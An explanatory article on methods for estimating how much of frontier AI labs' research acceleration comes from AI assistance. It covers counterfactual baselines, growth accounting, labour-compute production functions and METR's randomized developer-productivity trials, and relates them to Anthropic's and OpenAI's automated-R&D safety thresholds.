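# How much of AI research progress is due to AI assistance: methods of counterfactual attribution

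## What it means to credit AI with part of a laboratory's progress

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their AI models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and help analyse the results, and the companies say this speeds up research. Counterfactual attribution tries to estimate by how much. It credits AI assistance with the difference between the progress a laboratory made and the progress it would have made without that assistance.

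In November 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's speed-ups received different explanations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined unpublished data at Anthropic for eleven weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR roughly guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation.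 Both explanations may be right, since the companies differ, but model scores alone could not have shown how much of either speed-up was due to AI.

Suppose a laboratory's best model gained 10 points on a capability index last year and 18 points this year. Over the same period, the laboratory bought more chips, hired more researchers, used ideas published by other groups and gave its staff better AI tools. The slope ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) can be calculated directly from the gains and is 1.8, but it combines the effects of all these changes. To credit AI with its part, we need to estimate how many points the laboratory would have gained this year with the same chips, people and published ideas but no AI tools. If the answer is 12, AI gets credit for 6 of the 18 points. The AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which progress is faster than it would have been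 without AI, is 18 divided by 12, or 1.5. The other inputs alone would have raised the yearly gain from 10 points to 12.

### Potential outcomes and confounding

Statisticians call the 18 and the 12 potential outcomes, meaning the results for the same laboratory in the same year with and without the treatment, which here is AI. The effect of AI is the difference between them, or their ratio. The laboratory used AI, so anyone with access can measure the 18, but no one can measure the 12 because it never happened. Better benchmarks improve only the measurement of the 18.

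Medical researchers get around this by randomly choosing several hundred patients to receive a drug, withholding it from several hundred others, and comparing the averages. Random assignment makes the two groups alike. This method doesn't work for a laboratory, because it is a single case and the few companies that resemble it also use AI. Every estimate of AI's contribution therefore relies on a substitute for the missing 12, and can be no better than that substitute. The substitute may be last year's pace, engineers who agreed to work without the tools, a team still waiting for access, a researcher's own guess, or the output of a formula.

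Confounding is the error of using a stand-in that differs from the missing case in more than the use of AI. An analyst who takes last year's 10 points as the stand-in will credit AI with 8 points instead of 6, and the two extra points come from the chips, the new staff and the borrowed ideas. Computing power is an especially awkward confounder. A laboratory with twice the chips can train larger models and test more ideas, and it can also run more AI assistants for its staff, so AI use and model quality would rise together even if the assistants were useless.

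*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track several quantities an analyst would need to estimate AI's contribution: the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power across activities, and computing's share of research spending. The paper presents these as possible signs of automation. A shift of chips towards internal inference (running models for the company's own staff) could be a sign, as could a rising ratio of capital to labour. But the figures are more useful as controls than as proof of automation, because the ratio would also rise at a company that simply bought chips faster than it hired people.

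Progress can also increase the use of AI assistance, because better models make better assistants. A laboratory that has a good year for reasons unrelated to its tools ends the year with stronger tools and uses them more, so a correlation between use and progress will partly reflect the effect of progress on use.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster scaling of training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The other rival explanations are headcount, chips for experiments, published ideas and slow-maturing research of the kind Pachocki described. METR may well have considered these, but outsiders cannot tell how, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI from the published text, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Infobae reports that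 METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

The meaning of "80% of the acceleration" would be ambiguous even with a perfect estimate of the missing number. In the invented laboratory, AI multiplies the pace by 1.5 and everything else multiplies it by 1.2, so the pace rises from 10 points a year to 18. Removing AI would lose 6 points, and removing the growth in everything else would lose 3. These losses add up to 9 points, although the pace rose by only 8, because AI tools add more in a laboratory with more chips and people. AI's share therefore depends on how one assigns the overlap. METR's central figures are a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI. If AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have run at 1.2 times its old pace without it, and the AI-attributable acceleration is 2 divided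 by 1.2, or about 1.67. If one instead splits the doubling into factors that multiply together, AI's factor is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74. The difference is small compared with METR's own uncertainty, but both figures are clearly below 2.

### Without which AI?

"Without AI" can mean with no AI at all, with only the AI of some earlier year, or with everything except the newest model. Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research, uses "no AI assistance (or only 2020 AIs)" as its baseline. The two are nearly the same, since the systems of 2020 could do little of a researcher's job. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses more than one baseline. For help with novel chemical and biological weapons, it gives the example of a world with only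 the best models of 2023. For research speed, the baseline is a period without significant AI contributions.

The choice of baseline can change the answer several times over. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, the model multiplies productivity by 12 compared with no AI and by 2 compared with its predecessor. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic here. A company deciding whether one more release is dangerous may care about the factor of 2, while someone asking how much faster the whole enterprise now runs needs the factor of 12, or a better-supported estimate of it.

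In the system card released with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that if AI had caused a recent bend in its capability trend, the AI responsible was an earlier model, not the one under assessment. Greenblatt called this reasoning backward, though he considered it a minor to moderate flaw. He replied that if weaker models had produced a large acceleration, the stronger model should be expected to produce a still larger one. Anthropic is right about which model could have caused the past acceleration, since a model cannot have sped up research that came before it, but Greenblatt's inference is a better guide to what will happen next.

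Another flaw in historical baselines is that AI was already in use. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, and Chan and colleagues cite a survey from that year in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily. To the extent that those tools already helped, a comparison with that period measures only AI's additional effect and understates its full effect.

The estimate also depends on what the laboratory would have done with the money it spent on AI assistance. AI assistants run on chips, and chips used to answer engineers' questions cannot also be used to test a new training method. Suppose the invented laboratory would have used those chips for experiments and gained one more point from them. Its year without AI would then have brought 13 points instead of 12, and the acceleration would fall from 1.5 to about 1.38. If the chips would have served paying customers, or if the laboratory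 would never have bought them, the baseline stays at 12. Both baselines are valid, but 13 gives the net benefit of choosing AI over its best alternative, while 12 gives the gross effect of having the tools. An estimate is hard to use until its author says which effect it measures. The author also has to say whether rival laboratories keep their AI in the imagined world.

### Four meanings of "productivity uplift"

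Much of the public evidence is about people rather than laboratories, and it is given as a multiplier for how much AI raises staff productivity. Greenblatt wrote his essay because Anthropic had reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview without making clear what the number measured. He distinguishes four things it could measure.

A small example shows how they differ. Before AI, each member of a team of ten spent 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. With AI, each spends 10 hours on code and 30 on the rest. Those 10 hours now produce code that would have taken 90 hours to write by hand, and AI writes nine tenths of the lines. But much of this code consists of extra charts and rewrites that nobody would have bothered with before AI. The team needed only a third of it, which would have taken 30 hours by hand.

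| Meaning | The question behind it | This team |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, at everything and without AI, to be as productive as now? | About 1.5 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | By what factor would the staff have to grow, with similar people and no AI, to be as productive as now? | Perhaps 2 |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 3 times as long |
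| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work, for example of the lines of code, came from AI? | 90% |

Redoing the whole week by hand would take each person 120 hours instead of 40 (90 for the code and 30 for the rest), which gives the factor of 3. The work that mattered would have taken 60 hours, 30 for the code and 30 for the rest, so people who worked 1.5 times as fast would have done as well without AI. The figure for hiring is a guess. The team would have to grow by more than half to get the same benefit, because new colleagues need briefing and cannot shorten a series of experiments that must run in sequence. Greenblatt considers fractions like the 90% hard to convert into any of the other measures. It does not follow from the 90% that people now do a tenth of the work and therefore move ten times as fast.

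Cotra compares a tenfold serial uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to each researcher becoming a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much speed by hiring any number of people. If she is right, there may be no number of extra researchers equivalent to a large serial acceleration.

Greenblatt's best guess, made with low confidence, was that Anthropic's serial labour acceleration was about 1.55 at the time of Mythos Preview. If it had been 4, he estimated, overall AI progress would have been only about 1.75 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and because part of the progress comes from larger training runs. The labour multiplier is thus always larger than the resulting progress multiplier. People who quote the labour multiplier as if it measured progress overstate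 AI's contribution, often by a lot.

### What hangs on the answer

Developers have attached obligations to thresholds of this sort. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes AI self-improvement among its risk categories and distinguishes High from Critical capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a model with Critical capability, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework.

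Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a counterfactual. Under version 3.4 of its policy, effective since July 8, 2026, the company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" for reasons likely related to automation. The working test for such an acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities, compared with both "the rate we'd expect" and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to headcount, compute or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

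Doubling here means making two years of baseline progress in one year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency), a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). An earlier version of the test could be read as requiring a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach. Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April with version 3.1.

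"The rate we'd expect" is still ambiguous between the AI-attributable acceleration and the slope ratio. It could mean the rate expected today without AI but with today's chips and staff. AI alone would then have to double progress, and Anthropic fell short of that in October 2026 on METR's central figures, which imply a factor of about 1.7. The phrase could also mean the rate if the old trend had continued. Total progress would then have to double, but AI would need only to be a substantial part of the cause, and the same figures put Anthropic at the threshold.

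Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compares the present pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR looked back at the models of mid-July. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR's findings in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

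## Dividing progress between AI, people and computing power

Economists face a similar problem when they try to explain why a national economy grew, because its workforce, machines and technology all change at once and only the first two are easy to count. Growth accounting, which Robert Solow developed, measures the growth of each input, weights it by how strongly output depends on that input, and adds up the results. The remaining growth is called productivity growth, or the Solow residual. For an AI laboratory, the output is the speed of research, and the main inputs are staff and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas.

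Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff and quadruples its experiment compute, and its research then runs 3.3 times as fast. If 1% more staff raises research speed by 0.55%, and 1% more compute raises it by 0.45%, the two inputs account for a factor of 2^0.55 × 4^0.45, or about 2.73. The residual is 3.3 divided by 2.73, or about 1.21.

This residual includes the effect of AI assistance, which the counts of employees and chips for experiments leave out. A coding model helps the same people get more out of the same chips. Better management and ideas borrowed from a rival's paper do too, so the residual also includes their effects.

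The residual also reflects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which lowers it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses working figures in which research effort at leading laboratories and algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability) both triple each year. If tripling the effort only keeps efficiency growing at the same rate, each unit of effort yields a third of what it did a year earlier. AI tools could offset much of that decline and still leave the residual below 1, so a low residual doesn't prove that the tools did nothing.

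The weights are another source of error. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending. If an extra dollar spent on chips brought more progress than one spent on salaries, a well-run laboratory would move money into chips until the two brought equal progress. An input's share of spending would then equal its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input grows by 1%. The equality fails if the laboratory misjudges how much progress each input brings or cannot buy all the chips it wants.

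Small differences in the weights matter because computing power grows so fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Two of its researchers, Ho and Whitfill (2025), guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute makes up between 59% and 75% of research spending, with two thirds as their central value. With a weight of two thirds on compute and one third on labour, the invented laboratory's inputs account for a factor of about 3.17, and the residual shrinks from 21% to 4%. The change in weights alone removes most of AI's apparent contribution.

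Another approach is to treat AI as a separate input and measure the inference compute used to run it. Cunningham and colleagues do this in their model, but they found no data on how much laboratories spend on this compute. They cite OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Measuring compute would also miss part of AI's effect, because a better model does more with the same compute.

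### Two production functions

To go from inputs to research speed, one needs a production function. The simplest in common use is the Cobb-Douglas form:

research speed = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

Both inputs are multiples of their starting values. With a = 0.55 and fixed compute, each doubling of labour multiplies research speed by 1.46. The formula therefore sets no upper limit on research speed. Extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips, though each further chip lost takes more labour to replace.

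The constant-elasticity form makes room for harder bottlenecks:

research speed = [a × labour^ρ + (1−a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research speed approaches a limit that only more compute can raise. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates these limits for equal weights on labour and compute. With σ at about 0.83, unlimited labour could make research 32 times as fast. At about 0.7 the limit is roughly 6 times, and at 0.5 it is 2. If σ is zero, research speed depends only on the scarcer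 input. If σ is above 1, research could in principle continue with either input alone.

### From a labour multiplier to faster progress

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt used the Cobb-Douglas form to convert the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey into a rate of progress. He treated the uplift as a serial labour acceleration, held experiment compute constant and set the labour exponent a at 0.55. Algorithmic research then speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, and assumes that faster labour speeds up only the algorithmic share. Overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75. To double overall progress, algorithmic research would have to run 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3.

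Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they change the answer a good deal:

| Labour exponent (a) | Algorithmic research with a 4x labour acceleration | Overall AI progress | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

So the same survey answer could mean that progress is a third faster or that it has already doubled. With Greenblatt's best guess of 1.55 for the labour acceleration and his central exponent, progress would be about 18% faster. METR's Thomas Kwa applies such formulas to the growing volume of code.

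None of these exponents comes from observing how a laboratory responded to extra staff or chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 0.7 from US National Science Foundation figures on labour's share of research and development spending, which are a poor guide to AI laboratories because these spend unusually heavily on chips. The spending shares in Ho and Whitfill imply an exponent of about one third. But spending shares describe the effect of hiring more people, and making everyone work faster helps more than increasing staff by the same multiple. The right exponent for a serial acceleration is therefore probably higher than one third, but nobody knows by how much.

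The two-thirds share for algorithms is also uncertain. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) similarly separates computing power from "software", which includes architectures, training methods, better data and the tools built around a model. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly algorithmic gains that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The 1.5-fold estimate is for small models, and an estimate for frontier models is 2.5-fold. They also cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Without the figure for small models, these estimates imply that algorithms account for about 36% to 62% of progress on a logarithmic scale, which is below Greenblatt's two thirds. If the share is one half, a fourfold labour acceleration makes progress 1.57 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress requires a labour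 acceleration of about 7.4-fold.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave a far more conservative estimate. It put the uplift needed to double progress at "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which would be about fortyfold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this figure. With his constants, a fortyfold acceleration of labour would make overall progress more than five times as fast. He also understood the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require only about an eightfold acceleration to double progress.

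If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25 for Anthropic's figure to be right, a little below the bottom of Greenblatt's range. The figure could also be right with an exponent of 0.55 if compute were a bottleneck, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.56. Greenblatt allowed that the survey may instead have mostly captured a general impression, so that an answer of 40 would not mean a fortyfold acceleration of labour. He asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it, since the company was relying on it to decide how worried to be.

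The fourfold figure also appears in a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores into one number. They estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index, and that raising research effort by a given percentage raises algorithmic efficiency by the same percentage. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each new point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

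Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, well short of the threshold. Even 9% is a high estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is probably too high, and because a gain in labour does not raise research effort by the same proportion. Greenblatt's exponent would reduce the 9% to about 5%. However, the recent rise may have been steeper than the 16-point average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is increasing.

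### Shares that do not add up

Even someone who knew the production function exactly would have trouble dividing the credit. Suppose that AI doubles the effective labour of a laboratory's staff, hiring raises it by another factor of 1.5, and experiment compute triples. With a = 0.55, research speed rises from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. To find what each cause contributed, one can remove it and see how much speed the laboratory loses:

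| Cause | Loss if removed | Logarithmic share of the gain | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.95 | 35% | 0.70 |
| Hiring | 0.60 | 20% | 0.41 |
| Compute | 1.17 | 45% | 0.89 |
| Sum | 2.72 | 100% | 2.00 |

As in the earlier example of the invented laboratory, the losses add up to more than the total gain. AI would add only 0.46 to the original laboratory but adds 0.95 to one that already has the new staff and chips.

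Two conventions make the shares add up to the total gain. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of 3 splits exactly into parts for AI, hiring and compute. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the causes one at a time in each of the six possible orders and averages each cause's contribution. The two methods nearly agree here, and both attribute about 35% of the gain to AI.

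But according to the formula, the laboratory would have run at a speed of 2.05 without AI, losing nearly half its gain rather than 35%. Losing 35% would have left it at 2.3. The logarithmic share can still be converted into the AI-attributable acceleration, since 3 to the power 0.35 is about 1.46, but only because the Cobb-Douglas form multiplies its inputs. The Shapley value can't be converted this way, because it averages over hypothetical laboratories, such as one with AI tools but none of the new staff or chips.

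Both conventions also assume that hiring and chip purchases would have been the same without AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. If AI tools helped the laboratory produce better models and the income from those models paid for some of the chips, removing AI would reduce progress by more than 0.95.

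### Does computing power set the limit?

Greenblatt leans towards the Cobb-Douglas form, in which compute never sets a hard limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. A company that can easily replace people with chips should shift strongly towards chips as they become cheaper relative to wages. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and compute per employee rose so much that Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. That would imply that labour and compute replace each other easily and that compute is not a bottleneck.

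They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments at nearly the scale of the newest model. Such experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if experiments were hard to do without. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory does not permit a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

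The data are too limited to decide between the two. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount varies, so the estimate of −0.10 reflects how staffing moved with prices and contains no real information about how many experiments the companies ran.

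According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. It would do no harm if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that drift could badly distort the second estimate. Both also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

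Others have borrowed or assumed a value for the elasticity. Epoch researchers quoted by Forethought cited an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing and argued that a value this low would soon stop any acceleration from software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks within AI research are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1, and leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work.

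Forethought thinks the manufacturing figure is too low for AI research, because a washing-machine factory cannot test an idea on a small model first, and because more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not, which is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. Forethought's preferred range of 0.83 to 1 has weaker support, since it relies on judging a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold, or even thirtyfold, to be implausible.

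For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which AI multiplied cognitive labour 900-fold. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, which is broadly consistent with Forethought's range. With an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights, 900 times the labour would make research only about 10 times as fast.

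The elasticity matters less for present uplifts than for such scenarios. With compute fixed and a = 0.55, the constant-elasticity form gives these speeds for algorithmic research:

| Elasticity of substitution | 4x labour acceleration | 40x labour acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 1.9x | 3.8x |
| 0.83 (low end of Forethought's range) | 2.0x | 5.4x |
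| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.1x | 7.6x |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 2.5x | 17x |

For elasticities from 0.7 to 2.58, a fourfold acceleration makes algorithmic research between 1.9 and 2.5 times as fast. Varying the labour exponent gives a wider range, from 1.5 to 2.6. A precise estimate of the exponent is therefore more urgent for working out how much of today's progress is due to AI, although the elasticity matters just as much at a fortyfold acceleration.

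Experiments inside laboratories could improve estimates of both the exponent and the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would randomize both labour and compute across teams. Because that is expensive, they also suggest a much cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The first two answers would help estimate the exponent, and all three together would help estimate the elasticity. If Cobb-Douglas is right, the joint gain equals the product of the two separate gains. If compute is a tighter bottleneck than Cobb-Douglas implies, the joint gain should be larger than that product.

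## Randomized trials of work with and without AI

All these formulas start from a measured effect of AI on labour. Researchers can randomize tasks, people or teams within a laboratory, but not whole laboratories.

Suppose an engineer lists 40 tasks and tosses a coin for each to decide whether she may use AI on it. She does both sets over the same months, with the same colleagues, chips and published papers. If her company doubles its computing power halfway through, both sets benefit. Any difference in average completion time must come from AI or from chance, and a confidence interval shows how much chance could account for. Unlike growth accounting, the trial doesn't require an estimate of what the chips and new staff contributed. However, its result holds only under the conditions at that company, because an engineer who spends half the day waiting for chips gains less from fast coding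 than one who never waits.

Randomizing tasks compares each person's work with and without AI, so differences in skill cancel out. Randomizing people instead means that half use AI for every task and half for none, so differences in skill add noise. With eight people in each group, whose average task times vary by about 50% from person to person, the margin of error is roughly 50 percentage points either way, which is far too wide to detect a 20% speed-up. But randomizing people captures effects that carry over from one task to the next, such as knowing a piece of code well from having written it by hand. Randomizing teams also captures how colleagues affect each other, such as by reviewing each other's code, but a company has fewer teams than people.

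### METR's early-2025 trial

Some early trials of AI coding tools gave every programmer the same exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, by having programmers write a simple web server as quickly as possible. They measured a 56% speed-up. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles code in the model's training data.

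Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial using real work. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had already worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split into tasks of up to about two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Setting the tasks in advance matters because AI users may write longer code or split their work into more pieces, which raises counts of lines and submissions even if nothing more gets done.

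When AI was allowed, the developers could choose whether to use it, and they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%. Even with this many tasks, chance had made the AI-allowed group slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

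The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI much more than the tasks themselves, since they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with correlations of around 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

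Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons within the data. They found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, averaging more than a million lines of code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
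- The AI made no use of unwritten knowledge about the projects.

The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other explanations, including slow responses from the AI, lack of skill with the tools, and the possibility that people who rely heavily on AI had declined to join the trial. The evidence went against the remaining six, among them cheating, outdated models and the choice of statistical method. The subgroups were too small for firm conclusions, so the five supported explanations are best treated as hypotheses to test further.

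Because the developers were free to ignore the AI, a slowdown means they misjudged when it would help or accepted slower work because it took less effort. Some reported that working with AI was easier. The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools on mature projects, and Becker and colleagues warned that better models might reverse it.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole programming jobs instead of suggesting lines of code. METR published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and the newcomers' projects included smaller and younger ones. METR paid $50 an hour,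 less than in the first trial.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in task time means working 1.22 times as fast, and a 4% cut means working 1.04 times as fast. Both late-2025 intervals include zero. The newcomers' smaller gain is surprising, because the explanations for the first result suggest larger gains on small, young projects. The intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the gap, and so could differences in who agreed to take part.

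METR considered the estimates unreliable mainly because of selection. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users were missing. Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks high expectations of AI were the main cause, but the lower pay probably contributed.

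This also happened to a small extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do them without AI. The 19% figure may therefore overstate the slowdown across those developers' full workload.

An invented developer with ten tasks shows how much a single missing task can matter:

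| Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six small fixes | 2 | 2 |
| Three medium features | 4 | 3 |
| One large rewrite | 20 | 2 |

All ten tasks would take 44 hours without AI and 23 with it, a reduction of 48%. If the developer withholds the rewrite from the trial, the totals are 24 and 21 hours, a reduction of only 12.5%. METR's first trial used a regression on the logarithm of task time, which in effect averages the proportional change per task and gives a two-hour fix as much weight as a 20-hour rewrite. On that measure, withholding the rewrite lowers the estimated reduction from 27% to 9%. In both calculations, the random assignment works and the estimate is correct for the nine tasks submitted, but those tasks don't represent the developer's work.

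A trial can similarly underestimate the time AI saves if the developers it helps most refuse to join. If AI saves eight developers 10% of their time and two others 60%, the average saving is 20%. Without those two, the measured average falls to 10%.

Developers also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment, which undermines the comparison. METR found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would look quicker and AI's measured advantage would shrink. Agents also made time hard to record, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

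METR concluded that its estimate was likely a lower bound and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". That claim relies on what participants said and on the likely direction of the selection bias, since the intervals alone do not establish it.

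TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate the size of the bias in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The estimated speed-up was 6% across all the late-2025 data, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had a speed-up of 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and that these resembled those with the largest speed-ups, which raised the overall estimate to 20%.

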